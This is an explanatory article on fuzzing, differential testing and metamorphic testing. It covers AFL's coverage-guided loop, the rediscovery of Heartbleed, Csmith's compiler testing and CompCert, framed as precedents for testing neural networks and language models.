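# Software fuzzing and automated testing as precedents for finding failures in neural networks

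## What are fuzzing, differential testing and metamorphic testing?

Fuzzing, differential testing and metamorphic testing are automated methods for finding errors in software. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for failures. Differential testing gives the same input to several systems that should agree and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Software engineers developed all three for ordinary programs written by people, and researchers have since adapted them to neural networks, including large language models (LLMs), which generate text. The main difficulty is that much of what engineers know about thorough testing depends on counting which parts of the code their tests have run, and it is unclear what, if anything,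 could replace that count in a neural network.

### Inputs and oracles

Testing every possible input is rarely feasible. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers, which can receive 2^54 different pairs, or about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds on the machine he had in mind, so testing every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion multiplications a second, it would take about seven months. But processors now multiply 64-bit integers, and testing all 2^128 pairs at that speed would take around 10^22 years. The circuit will multiply only a negligible share of the possible pairs in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so it has to be right on all of them. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

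That maxim has exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can prove a function correct by running it on every input, if the number of inputs is finite and, in practice, small. It adds that a tester can instead prove a limited claim, such as that a function works for any date within 10,000 years of today. That range has about seven million dates, which a computer can test quickly. Most interesting programs take in files, text, images or network traffic, so testers can try only a tiny sample of the possible inputs.

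A tester therefore needs a way to choose inputs and a way to recognise a wrong output. Testers call the second an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues judge that automation has come much further with inputs than with oracles, and that the lack of oracles holds back automated testing as a whole. They collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012. The largest group, 317, relied on a formal specification, an exact written statement of what the program should do. They note that testers in industry mostly have no such document and must check outputs by hand.

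People can't check the output of some programs, even by hand. In a 1982 paper, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called these programs "non-testable" because people write them to find answers they don't already know. Examples include a program that simulates next week's weather and one that computes the billionth digit of pi.

An oracle can be wrong in two ways. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it never accepts incorrect behaviour, and complete if it never rejects correct behaviour. An incomplete oracle yields false positives, which are reported failures that are not failures. In general no oracle is both sound and complete, and each of the three techniques involves some compromise between missed errors and false positives.

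### Branches, code paths and code coverage

The following Python function splits a restaurant bill. Each voucher takes 5 off the bill, and a bill still over 100 gets a 10 per cent discount.

```
def share(bill, people, vouchers):
    if vouchers > 0:
        bill = bill - 5 * vouchers
    if bill > 100:
        bill = bill * 0.9
    return bill / people
```

A branch is one of the ways the program can continue from an "if" statement. This function has four branches, two for whether there are vouchers and two for whether the bill is above 100. A code path is one complete sequence of instructions and branches that the program can follow on an input. This function also has four code paths, because either outcome of the first "if" can precede either outcome of the second. A longer program with thirty such "if" statements in a row has 60 branches but as many as 2^30 code paths, about a billion.

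Coverage measures how much of a system a test suite (the set of inputs that the tester uses) has exercised. Code coverage applies this measure to the program's text, usually as a percentage of lines or branches. For example, the test share(200, 4, 1), a bill of 200 for four people with one voucher, runs every line, so line coverage is 100 per cent, but it takes only two of the four branches. A second test, share(60, 3, 0), takes the other two. The test suite now has full branch coverage, although it has followed only two of the four code paths.

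Testers measure how much of a program's code their tests run because a test can't reveal an error in code it never runs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a paper on testing neural networks, gives the example of a conventional program whose bug appears only when the input is the number 0xdeadbeef. A random 32-bit input has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the bug, but a coverage report would show that no test had taken the branch containing it.

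Full branch coverage still leaves two errors in the bill-splitting function. If the number of people is 0, the function tries to divide by zero and crashes, meaning that Python halts it with an error message. The input share(10, 2, 3), with three vouchers against a bill of 10, runs to the end but returns a wrong answer, −2.5, which would mean that the restaurant owed each guest money. The wrong answer is much harder to catch automatically because, unlike the crash, recognising it requires knowing that the function computes each person's share of a bill.

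Barr and colleagues call crash detection an implicit oracle because it relies only on the general knowledge that a crash is nearly always an error. (They note exceptions, such as software whose purpose is to find crashes.) In the terms above, this oracle is nearly complete, because it raises few false alarms, but very far from sound, because it accepts every wrong answer produced without a crash.

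### What each technique supplies

Fuzzing is mainly a way of choosing inputs. The word comes from a 1990 paper by Barton Miller and colleagues, who used "fuzz" for a program that feeds random characters to another program. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs drawn from a range that extends beyond the expected inputs. The inputs of interest are those the programmer may not have thought of. Many fuzzers start from a seed, usually a well-formed input, and alter it. For example, someone fuzzing a photo viewer might start with an ordinary photo, change a few bytes of the file at random, open the result, and repeat this millions of times, recording every file that crashes the viewer. More advanced fuzzers also use code coverage to decide which altered files to keep as new seeds.

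Early fuzzers checked only for crashes, as Manès and colleagues recount. This is a large part of why the method scales. Practically no input should make a program crash, so a fuzzer can test any input without needing the correct output. It would sooner or later try the bill-splitting function with 0 people and report the crash. But it could also produce the input that gives −2.5, perhaps thousands of times, and report nothing.

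Differential testing provides an oracle for such wrong answers. If two spreadsheet programs open the same file and show different totals, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without adding up the column. The idea predates the name, and Barr and colleagues trace it to the pseudo-oracle of Davis and Weyuker, a second version of a program that a different team writes independently, perhaps in another programming language. With three or more versions, the tester can also treat the output that most versions share as the probable right answer. Engineers have used the method on compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions and where several products ought to behave alike.

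Differential testing can miss a bug if two teams make the same mistake, because their systems will agree. When two systems disagree, the test doesn't identify which one is faulty. If the task has several acceptable answers, both systems may be correct, and the difference is then a false positive.

Metamorphic testing needs only one system. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) credits the method to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. In its description, the tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and reports a failure if the two outputs are not related as expected. A rule for how the outputs should relate is called a metamorphic relation. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program p that computes e^x. Since e^a · e^(−a) = 1, p(0.3) · p(−0.3) should equal 1, within a small rounding error, and the tester can check this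 without knowing e^0.3.

The relation doesn't have to be numerical. For example, a search for pages about "cats or dogs" should not return fewer results than a search for "cats" alone, and researchers have tested Google and Yahoo! with relations much like this one. These tests don't require knowing which pages on the web are about cats. A relation takes some thought to write down, but testers can then use it to check a program on any number of automatically generated inputs, an economic advantage that Terragni stresses. The check is only partial, since a broken program that returns 1 for every input would satisfy the exponential relation. Barr and colleagues consider finding good relations automatically to be the method's biggest challenge.

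Testers often combine fuzzing with differential or metamorphic testing, because fuzzing is strongest at generating inputs and the other two are strongest at providing an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a program's output is wrong. The fuzzer generates the inputs, and the test checks whether two systems agree on them or whether an expected relation holds between outputs.

### Neural networks

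A neural network is a large arithmetic formula made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron receives a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. With ReLU, the neuron's output on a given input, called its activation, is max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. In a network that classifies photographs, as Pei and colleagues describe it, early layers respond to edges and colours, while later ones combine these into noses, wheels or headlights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. It starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's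 error on a large set of examples.

LLMs use a design called the transformer. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that the core of the design is self-attention, which recomputes each token's representation using the other tokens. The model derives three lists of numbers from every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others, converts the resulting scores into proportions that add up to 1, and uses these to mix the values. The formula is softmax(qkᵀ/√d)·v, where d is the length of a key and softmax is the conversion into proportions. Layers of ordinary neurons alternate with the attention steps. A model that writes text produces one token, appends it to the text so far, and runs the whole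 computation again for the next.

### Written branches and learned weights

Both of the tester's needs are harder to meet with a neural network. Fuzzers can use crashes as an oracle, but neural networks hardly ever crash. A network that labels a photograph of a cat as a lorry finishes its computation just as it would for a correct label. With LLMs, it can be hard even to define a wrong answer. Terragni notes that their outputs are open-ended, highly sensitive to context and variable from run to run, that one input can have several valid responses, and that human judges may not agree on what counts as correct.

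The choice of inputs raises a more basic problem. In the bill-splitting function, a programmer wrote a separate line for bills with vouchers, and a coverage tool can report whether any test has run it. A network also treats different inputs differently, but it does so through its weights rather than through separate lines of code. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz* that a basic network is a sequence of matrix multiplications (multiplying and adding whole tables of numbers at once), each followed by a simple operation on every result. The software that carries these out may contain many branches, but many of them depend on the size of the tables, which the network's design fixes, and the input values have little effect on which branches the software takes. The software will therefore often run the same lines and take the same branches for the cat and the lorry.

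Pei and colleagues found that code coverage, the usual standard in software testing, is of little use for judging how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. In most of the systems they tested, a single randomly chosen input reached 100 per cent code coverage. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose activation passes a chosen threshold on at least one test input. The same single input scored below 10 per cent on that measure.

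A ReLU neuron acts something like a branch in code. When the sum is positive, the neuron passes it on. Otherwise it outputs zero and, as Pei and colleagues note, has no influence on the neurons after it. A network with 100 such neurons could in principle show 2^100 different patterns of zero and non-zero activations. These patterns resemble code paths, but the programmer who wrote "vouchers > 0" could explain why that branch is there and what should happen on either side of it. The point at which a neuron switches on is a by-product of training, and even the network's developers mostly do not know what rule, if any, it expresses.

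## How does coverage-guided fuzzing find bugs that code reviewers miss?

Fuzzing got its name from *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* by Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990). They recount that the study began when one of them was working from home over a dial-up connection during a storm. The rain added stray characters to what he typed, and these crashed basic UNIX programs that people generally assumed to be reliable.

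### Testing with random characters

To find out how common the problem was, they wrote a generator of random characters and fed its output, up to 100,000 characters at a time, to 88 utilities, the programs that come with an operating system, such as text editors, compilers and mail readers. Some streams contained only printable characters, and others included control characters or the zero byte. A utility failed if it crashed or ran on without finishing. They did not check whether the other runs produced correct output. On the six versions of UNIX they tested broadly, between 24.5 and 33.3 per cent of the utilities failed. IBM's AIX had the lowest rate, but 12 of 49 utilities failed there even though it had gone through commercial product testing.

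Many of the causes were simple. The utility tsort, for example, reserved room for 50 characters and then read a word of any length, so a longer word overwrote whatever came next in memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. The Internet worm of 1988 spread partly by exploiting one.

Miller has repeated the test several times. *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) found that the systems that could be compared had become noticeably more reliable but still failed at significant rates. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) crashed or hung 9 of 74 utilities on Linux (12 per cent), 12 of 76 on macOS (16 per cent) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19 per cent). The Linux rate had been 9 per cent in 1995 and the macOS rate 7 per cent in 2006. These rates are only loosely comparable, because the newer test used much larger inputs, and nine utilities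 failed only on inputs bigger than any in the earlier studies. But several of the bugs dated from 1994, and regular use of the same simple method could have caught them much earlier.

Purely random input can fail to reach a program's deeper code. In the 1995 study, Miller's group sent random bytes to programs that use the X Window System, a graphical interface whose messages have a fixed format. Most of these tests got no further than the code that processes the format. The group reached deeper code, and found more bugs, by making the random input more and more like valid messages. This required writing knowledge of the format into the testing tool by hand, whereas coverage-guided fuzzers can discover much of it automatically.

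### The AFL loop

The best-known coverage-guided fuzzer is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013. Other developers now maintain a successor, AFL++. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, which Zalewski wrote for the original program, describes a loop that comes down to five steps:

1. Pick a seed from a queue of inputs. At the start, the queue holds only the files that the tester supplied.
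2. Alter the seed. AFL begins with a fixed series of small changes, such as flipping each bit in turn, adding small numbers, and inserting values that often cause trouble, like 0 or the largest possible integer. Later it makes several random changes at once and splices parts of different inputs together.
3. Run the program on the altered input, and stop it if it takes much longer than usual.
4. Record which branch transitions occurred during the run and roughly how often each one occurred. A branch transition is a move from one block of code to another.
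5. Add the altered input to the queue if anything in this record is new, and otherwise discard it. Then go back to step 1.

AFL stores any input that crashes the program separately for the tester to examine.

Step 4 relies on instrumentation, which means extra instructions that the compiler inserts at every branch point. Each block of code receives a random number when the program is compiled. Whenever the program enters a block, the extra instructions combine that block's number with the previous block's number and add 1 to the matching cell of a table with 65,536 cells. The formula for the cell is

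cell = current XOR (previous >> 1)

where XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and ">> 1" shifts a number one bit to the right. Without the shift, a move from A to B would land in the same cell as a move from B to A. Different transitions do sometimes share a cell, about 7 per cent of them in a program with 10,000 branches, and AFL can then overlook something new. In return, the table is small enough to check within microseconds.

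Recording the transitions between blocks gives more information than recording only which blocks ran. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E have the same line coverage, but only the first contains the transition from C to D. This matters, according to Zalewski, because security bugs come more often from an unexpected order of events than from merely reaching a new block.

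AFL counts how many times an input takes each branch in the program and sorts the counts into eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. If a loop normally runs once and an altered input makes it run twice, AFL keeps that input. It ignores a change from 47 iterations to 48 because both counts fall in the same range.

AFL also ignores the code path as a whole. A program can have far more code paths than branches, so a fuzzer that kept an input for each new path would fill its queue with near-duplicates. Because AFL keeps inputs only for new transitions and new ranges, its queue usually holds between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs.

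Zalewski measured how much each part of this record helps by running AFL on GNU patch, which applies a list of edits to a file. He started AFL with a text file that was not a valid list of edits.

| What guided the fuzzer | Blocks reached | Transitions reached |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the seed alone) | 156 | 163 |
| Nothing (blind changes to the seed) | 228 | 265 |
| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 |
| New transitions | 1,452 | 2,070 |
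| New transitions and new counts | 1,765 | 2,597 |

The blind fuzzer made roughly as many runs as the guided ones but reached only about an eighth as many blocks as the full version of AFL. Zalewski, who wrote AFL, tested only one program and measured code reached rather than bugs found. In a second experiment, he used a valid list of edits as the seed and allowed only simple changes. The gap was much smaller. Blind fuzzing reached 1,101 blocks and AFL reached 1,452, and AFL found the only crash. Coverage guidance seems to help most when the tester has no good examples to start from.

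### Why one byte at a time is easier than four

For example, this function checks its input one letter (one byte) at a time and crashes only if the input is "FUZZ".

```
def check(data):
    if data[0] == "F":
        if data[1] == "U":
            if data[2] == "Z":
                if data[3] == "Z":
                    crash()
```

A byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses four bytes at random has a 1 in 256^4 chance of reaching the crash on each try. On average, it needs about 4.3 billion tries.

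Now suppose that a fuzzer starts from "AAAA" and always changes one random byte of the input it kept most recently. To pass the first check, it must pick the first of four positions and the right one of 256 values, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. When it succeeds, the program takes a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps the new input, say "FAAA". Passing the second check also takes 1,024 tries on average, because the "F" is already in place. If a change overwrites the "F", the program reaches no new branch and the fuzzer discards that input. All four checks together take about 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tries. At 1,000 runs a second, the guided fuzzer needs about four seconds and the blind one about 50 days.

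The gap between blind guessing and the guided method widens quickly as inputs get longer. For n bytes and n checks, blind guessing takes 256^n tries and the guided method takes 256n². With eight bytes, that is about 18 quintillion tries against 16,384. AFL changes inputs on a more elaborate schedule, but the principle is the same. The university exercise *Tut10* has students give AFL the seed "AAAA", let it search for an input beginning with "HI!" that crashes a small program, and stop it after a few seconds.

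The programmer could also have written the function like this:

```
def check(data):
    if data == "FUZZ":
        crash()
```

It gives the same result on every four-letter input, but the fuzzer can no longer find the word one letter at a time. "FUZA" now takes the same branch as "AAAA", so the fuzzer discards it. Only the complete word produces a new transition, so the search again takes about 4.3 billion guesses. The 0xdeadbeef bug from the previous section can be just as hard to reach, because knowing that no test has taken a branch doesn't help the fuzzer get closer to it.

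Testers can get around this by giving the fuzzer a dictionary of words that the program is likely to recognise, or by having the compiler split a long comparison into single bytes, which brings the search back down to thousands of tries. Splitting the comparison doesn't change what the program does or fix its bug, so the fuzzer's guidance comes entirely from how the code divides the check into branches.

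*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (Zalewski, 2014) demonstrates both the power of the method and this limit on real software. Zalewski gave AFL a text file containing only the word "hello" and had it test djpeg, a program that reads JPEG images. djpeg rejected the file. When AFL changed the first byte to 255, djpeg still rejected it but took a slightly different code path, because every JPEG file starts with that byte. AFL kept the input and soon found the right second byte as well. After about six hours and several hundred million runs on an eight-core computer, it had produced a valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall. Using that image as a seed, it quickly made more varied pictures that used other features of the format. AFL had no information about images except which branches djpeg took. Zalewski warned that it would do much worse with formats such as PNG, where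 a program may compare many bytes in a single step.

### Sanitizers and Heartbleed

A fuzzer can run faulty code and still miss the bug if the fault has no visible effect. A buffer overflow, for example, may overwrite data that the program does not use until much later, or never uses again. Miller and colleagues encountered this problem in 1990. Mistakenly reading from memory address zero crashed a program on a Sun computer but went unnoticed on a VAX, which allowed the read and returned meaningless data.

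Sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler adds to a program for testing, turn many of these silent errors into crashes. The most widely used one, AddressSanitizer, records which parts of memory the program may use and leaves forbidden gaps around each block of data. It checks every read and write against this record and stops the program with a report at the first one outside the permitted memory. Other sanitizers detect arithmetic overflow or memory that the program reads before storing anything in it. The checks slow the program down, so developers normally leave them out of the released version.

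A sanitizer catches a large class of errors that crash detection alone would miss, but it is still an implicit oracle, so it would not flag a restaurant bill of −2.5 per person. As Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) point out in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, a sanitizer can catch errors only on inputs that reach the faulty code. Testers therefore pair sanitizers with coverage-guided fuzzing.

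Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. OpenSSL's heartbeat feature lets one computer check that another is still there by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also states how long the message is. From 2012 to 2014, OpenSSL did not check the stated length. If someone sent 3 bytes and claimed to have sent 20,000, the server replied with those 3 bytes and about 20,000 more from its own memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The server did not crash, so a fuzzer that detected only crashes could have sent such a message thousands of times without reporting anything.

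Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, reports that a year after Heartbleed became public, the journalist and security researcher Hanno Böck rediscovered it with AFL and AddressSanitizer, using a fairly simple set-up that did not rely on details of the bug. AFL supplies files, but OpenSSL reads messages from a network, so he wrote a small program that reads the opening messages of a connection from a file. The search took about six hours, according to his slides, *Fix all the bugs*. The Google engineer Kostya Serebryany later showed that libFuzzer, another coverage-guided fuzzer, could find the bug in five minutes. Google's *Finding Heartbleed* now uses it as a practice exercise.

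Böck already knew that this library contained a serious bug, and he pointed the fuzzer at the part that handles new connections. In a mailing-list discussion of his result, Zalewski (2015) asked why nobody had done the same with AFL earlier, and whether the set-up had been too counterintuitive. Arnold (2015) replied that storing network messages as files was clever but took effort and would not extend far beyond the start of a connection. The experiment therefore shows that a fuzzer can find Heartbleed once someone has connected it to the right code and added a sanitizer, but not that routine fuzzing at the time would have found it.

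Google has since made fuzzing routine for a large amount of software. By about 2020, its fuzzers had found more than 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and more than 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. As of May 2025, OSS-Fuzz, its free service for open-source developers, listed more than 13,000 vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit) and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects. These totals show that fuzzing finds many bugs that survived whatever checks the projects already used, but they don't measure how many bugs those checks had already removed.

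Random characters can still trigger failures that coverage-guided fuzzing misses. Shafique and colleagues tested two versions of ten Linux utilities, one written by people and one by an AI system, with AFL++ and an updated form of Miller's original generator. AFL++ found 17 of the 24 distinct failures, and the random generator found 11. Both found the same four hangs, but they had no crashes in common. Three of the random generator's seven crashes were in `less`, a program for reading text files that the researchers could not run under AFL++, so the set-up explains part of the difference.

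### Why reviewers missed these bugs

A bug in released software does not prove that a reviewer read the code and missed it. Miller's studies of the standard utilities do not record who reviewed the code, and some of the faulty lines may have gone unread for years. Heartbleed has a clearer history. A second OpenSSL developer reviewed the change that introduced the bug before the project accepted it, and the bug then stayed in released versions for two years. Neel Mehta of Google, one of the people who eventually discovered it, did so by reading OpenSSL's code line by line. The question is why earlier reviewers missed a bug that could be found by reading the code.

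One explanation is that reviewers share the programmer's assumptions about which inputs are plausible. Several bugs fit this explanation. In adb, a debugger that Miller and colleagues tested in 1990, a loop read characters until the end of a line, so it never ended if the file stopped mid-line. Miller's team guessed that the programmer had thought this unlikely. Shafique and colleagues found a similar case in tnftp, a file-transfer program. One of its commands takes two file-name patterns and looks for a space between them, and the program crashes if the user types a tab instead. A reviewer who also expects a space would see nothing wrong with the code, but a fuzzer will try tabs too.

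Assumptions don't seem to be the main cause, though, because the missing check is often present elsewhere in the same program, where the same input could arrive. In ctags, a tool that indexes source code, Miller and colleagues traced a crash to a loop that copies text without checking whether there is room for it, although a second loop a few lines further down does check. The mistake seems to date from 1994. The command shell dash has a similar bug. Characters outside the basic English set can turn into negative numbers, and the program normally corrects for this before using them to look something up in a table, but one code path skips the correction. Heartbleed may be the clearest case. The published standard for the heartbeat feature tells programmers to discard a message whose stated length is too large, and the programmer who left out that check had helped write the standard, so he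 knew that such a message could arrive.

These look like lapses of attention, and they are probably hard for a reviewer to spot because the surrounding code handles the same danger correctly.

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson et al., 2013) suggests that such oversights are common. The researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. The reviewers had been told to look for security problems, so they had reason to think about hostile inputs. The application was also small, so the amount of code can hardly explain the result on its own. However, the result may not apply to the bugs in this section, because flaws in web applications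 are often quite different from the memory errors that fuzzers are best at finding.

In larger programs, the amount and complexity of code must make bugs harder for reviewers to find. Miller and colleagues describe a bug in csh, another command shell, that depends on two separate parts of the program. Typing "!o%8f" tells the shell to repeat the last command that began with "o%8f". If there is none, one part of the shell builds an error message that includes those characters, and another part prints it. The printing routine treats "%8f" as an instruction to print a number, but the shell hasn't supplied one, so it crashes. Each part looks reasonable by itself. To see the bug, a reviewer would have to follow the text from one part to the other and remember what a per cent sign means there. The number of such combinations of parts grows much faster than the number of lines. A fuzzer can trigger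 the crash without tracing this connection, if it happens to produce the right characters.

In the study by Shafique and colleagues, careful review came directly before fuzzing, which is rare, although the reviewers were AI systems. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write new versions of the ten utilities from their manuals. Separate AI agents then audited each program for security flaws, up to 20 times, until they reported nothing serious. The agents could use sanitizers but not fuzzers. A single audit was often incomplete. For example, one audit of the less utility led to a fix in one place where the program failed to close a file. The next audit found three more places with the same mistake, and a later one found another.

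After the audits, fuzzing exposed five failures in the AI-written programs, compared with 19 in the standard versions. Three of the five were in existing libraries that the programs called. The other two were calculations so slow that they looked like hangs, so none was a memory error in the new code. The lower count can't be credited to the audits alone, because the AI system also wrote the programs under strict security rules, and there is no comparable record of how people had reviewed the standard versions. But the result fits the view that a reviewer who reads the code often enough can see most of these bugs, and that reviewers, human or AI, rarely check the libraries that the code calls.

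## How can software be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Crash detection and sanitizers catch only errors that break a general rule, such as a read outside the permitted memory. A compiler can make serious mistakes without breaking any such rule. For example, it can translate a correct program into machine code that computes the wrong number, an error called a miscompilation, and finish normally without a warning. Testers who don't know the right number can still find the error by comparing the outputs of one program compiled by several compilers, or of several related programs compiled by one compiler.

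### Comparing several compilers

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, named differential testing and described how the computer maker DIGITAL used it on C compilers. Testers compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers, ran the compiled versions of each program, and compared their outputs. If one output differed, or a compiler crashed or never finished, the program might have exposed a bug. Disagreements were rare, but computers could run millions of tests, so the method turned up new bugs every day.

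Generating random programs that are worth compiling is hard. McKeeman distinguishes seven levels of quality. Random characters, the lowest level, rarely get past the part of the compiler that splits text into words. Higher levels add valid words, correct grammar and matching types, and the highest produces programs that run and print enough values to compare. Even the lower levels exposed bugs, such as a compiler that rejected the number zero if it had too many leading zeros. At a higher level, a compiler gave a wrong answer for `x != 0 ? x/x : 1`, which means "x divided by x, or 1 if x is zero" and should always equal 1.

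Differences between compilers can also be false positives, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. Whenever two outputs differed, DIGITAL's system regenerated the program with a check around every arithmetic operation. If a check showed that the program had done something the standard does not define, the system discarded the test.

It then shortened the remaining programs automatically. It tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1, and kept each change only if the failure still occurred. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, but often took 10,000 or more compilations.

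DIGITAL's developers sometimes objected to the results, saying that nobody would write such code and that they already had enough real errors to fix. McKeeman thought they had a point and recommended the method mainly for software with few known bugs.

### Csmith

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) took differential testing much further with a program generator called Csmith. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store, for which the compiler may produce any result. It also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several results. If compilers disagree on a program that depends on either kind, that doesn't show that any of them is wrong. DIGITAL's system filtered out such programs after the outputs had differed, whereas Csmith avoids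 generating them.

It builds a program piece by piece:

1. Csmith picks a kind of statement or expression at random from those that C's grammar allows at that point. If the choice makes no sense there, such as a command to continue a loop outside any loop, it picks again.
2. It fills in the details, such as which variables to use, and creates new variables or functions where it needs them.
3. It works out which memory addresses the new code might use and which variables it might read or change. If the code could use an invalid address, or if its result could depend on an order that the standard leaves open, Csmith throws the new piece away.
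4. When the program is complete, Csmith adds instructions to print a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of the program's global variables.

Whether some operations are safe depends on values that Csmith can't determine when it generates the program. It therefore replaces risky arithmetic with small functions that check whether the result will fit, and it keeps list positions in range.

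The tester compiles the program with several compilers, compares the checksums that the compiled versions output, and takes the most common one as probably right. About 10 per cent of the programs seem never to finish, so the test stops them after a time limit.

A vote can pick the wrong output if most of the compilers share a mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because each compiler first translates the program into its own internal form, and most bugs occur in the steps that work on that form. But their method could not have revealed a mistake shared by every compiler in a test. Such mistakes may occur in other software, since Knight and Leveson had earlier run an experiment in which separately written versions of a program had many errors in common.

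Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 bugs their highest priority, meaning they had to be fixed before the next release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. For example, the version of GCC supplied with one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned "true".

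### Why these bugs are hard to see

Reading the source code of a miscompiled program won't reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the compiler. The compiler's code can also look reasonable. Compilers rewrite programs to make them faster, and before each rewrite they check that it won't change what the program does. Yang and colleagues found that errors in this check were the most common cause of the miscompilations.

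One version of LLVM, for example, had a rule for shortening the condition "x equals a, or x is less than b" to "x is less than b". This is correct if a is less than b, because any x equal to a is then also less than b. But LLVM compared a and b as unsigned numbers, which can't be negative. It therefore applied the rule to "x equals 0, or x is less than −3", because the 32 bits that represent −3 as a signed number represent 4,294,967,293 as an unsigned one. The compiled program then gave the wrong answer when x was 0. To find the bug by reading the code, a reviewer would have had to notice that a sensible-looking comparison was of the wrong type.

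Ordinary tests can run such a line many times without using the numbers that make it fail. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's test suite, line coverage rose only from 75.13 to 75.58 per cent and branch coverage from 46.26 to 47.11 per cent. Yet Csmith had found many bugs that the suite had missed. Yang and colleagues suspect that line and branch coverage are too shallow to measure what the random programs add.

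Reporting a miscompilation is also harder than reporting a crash. Csmith found the most distinct crashes when its programs averaged 81 kilobytes, and developers will reasonably ignore a report based on a random program of that size. The tools then available for shortening programs automatically often introduced undefined behaviour. For example, if a tool deletes the line that gives a variable its first value, compilers may disagree about the shorter program without any of them being wrong. Yang and colleagues used compiler warnings and other checks to catch these cases, and did part of the shortening by hand.

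### CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler whose core is formally verified by a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Csmith still found errors in CompCert, including six in the front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not cover. In one of these, CompCert failed to treat −1 as smaller than a value that could only be 0 or 1.

Two other bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit on the size of a certain number in an instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions with numbers that were too large, and the next tool in the chain rejected them. The proof was still sound for the processor as formally described.

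CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of these reports. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 and found no miscompilations. It was the only compiler they tested with this result, and it had none of the optimisation-stage errors they had found in every other compiler. This is strong evidence that the proof prevented the kinds of error it covered. However, CompCert supports only part of C and performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so its record doesn't show that developers could verify those larger compilers at a reasonable cost.

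### Metamorphic relations

Where no second system exists, testers can use metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu observed in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) that testers normally learn little more from a test once the program has passed it, and proposed using each passed test to construct new ones.

One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every connection works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. A tester can therefore swap the two points, run the program again and compare the distances. In their example, this check reveals that the program updates its distances incorrectly.

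To define a metamorphic relation formally, let f be the function that a program should compute. The relation consists of a condition R_in on two inputs and a condition R_out on the corresponding outputs, such that, for all inputs x₁ and x₂,

if R_in(x₁, x₂), then R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

The tester runs the actual program p on a source input x₁ and a follow-up input x₂ that satisfy R_in, then checks whether R_out(p(x₁), p(x₂)) holds. If it doesn't, the program must be wrong on at least one of the two inputs. Relations can also involve more than two runs, or compare outputs with inputs.

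Consider a program for the sine function, which satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x). In this case, R_in is x₂ = π − x₁, and R_out requires the two outputs to be equal, apart from a small rounding error. The sine of x is the sum of an infinite series that begins x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, but this faulty program stops after three terms:

```
def sine(x):
    return x - x**3/6 + x**5/120
```

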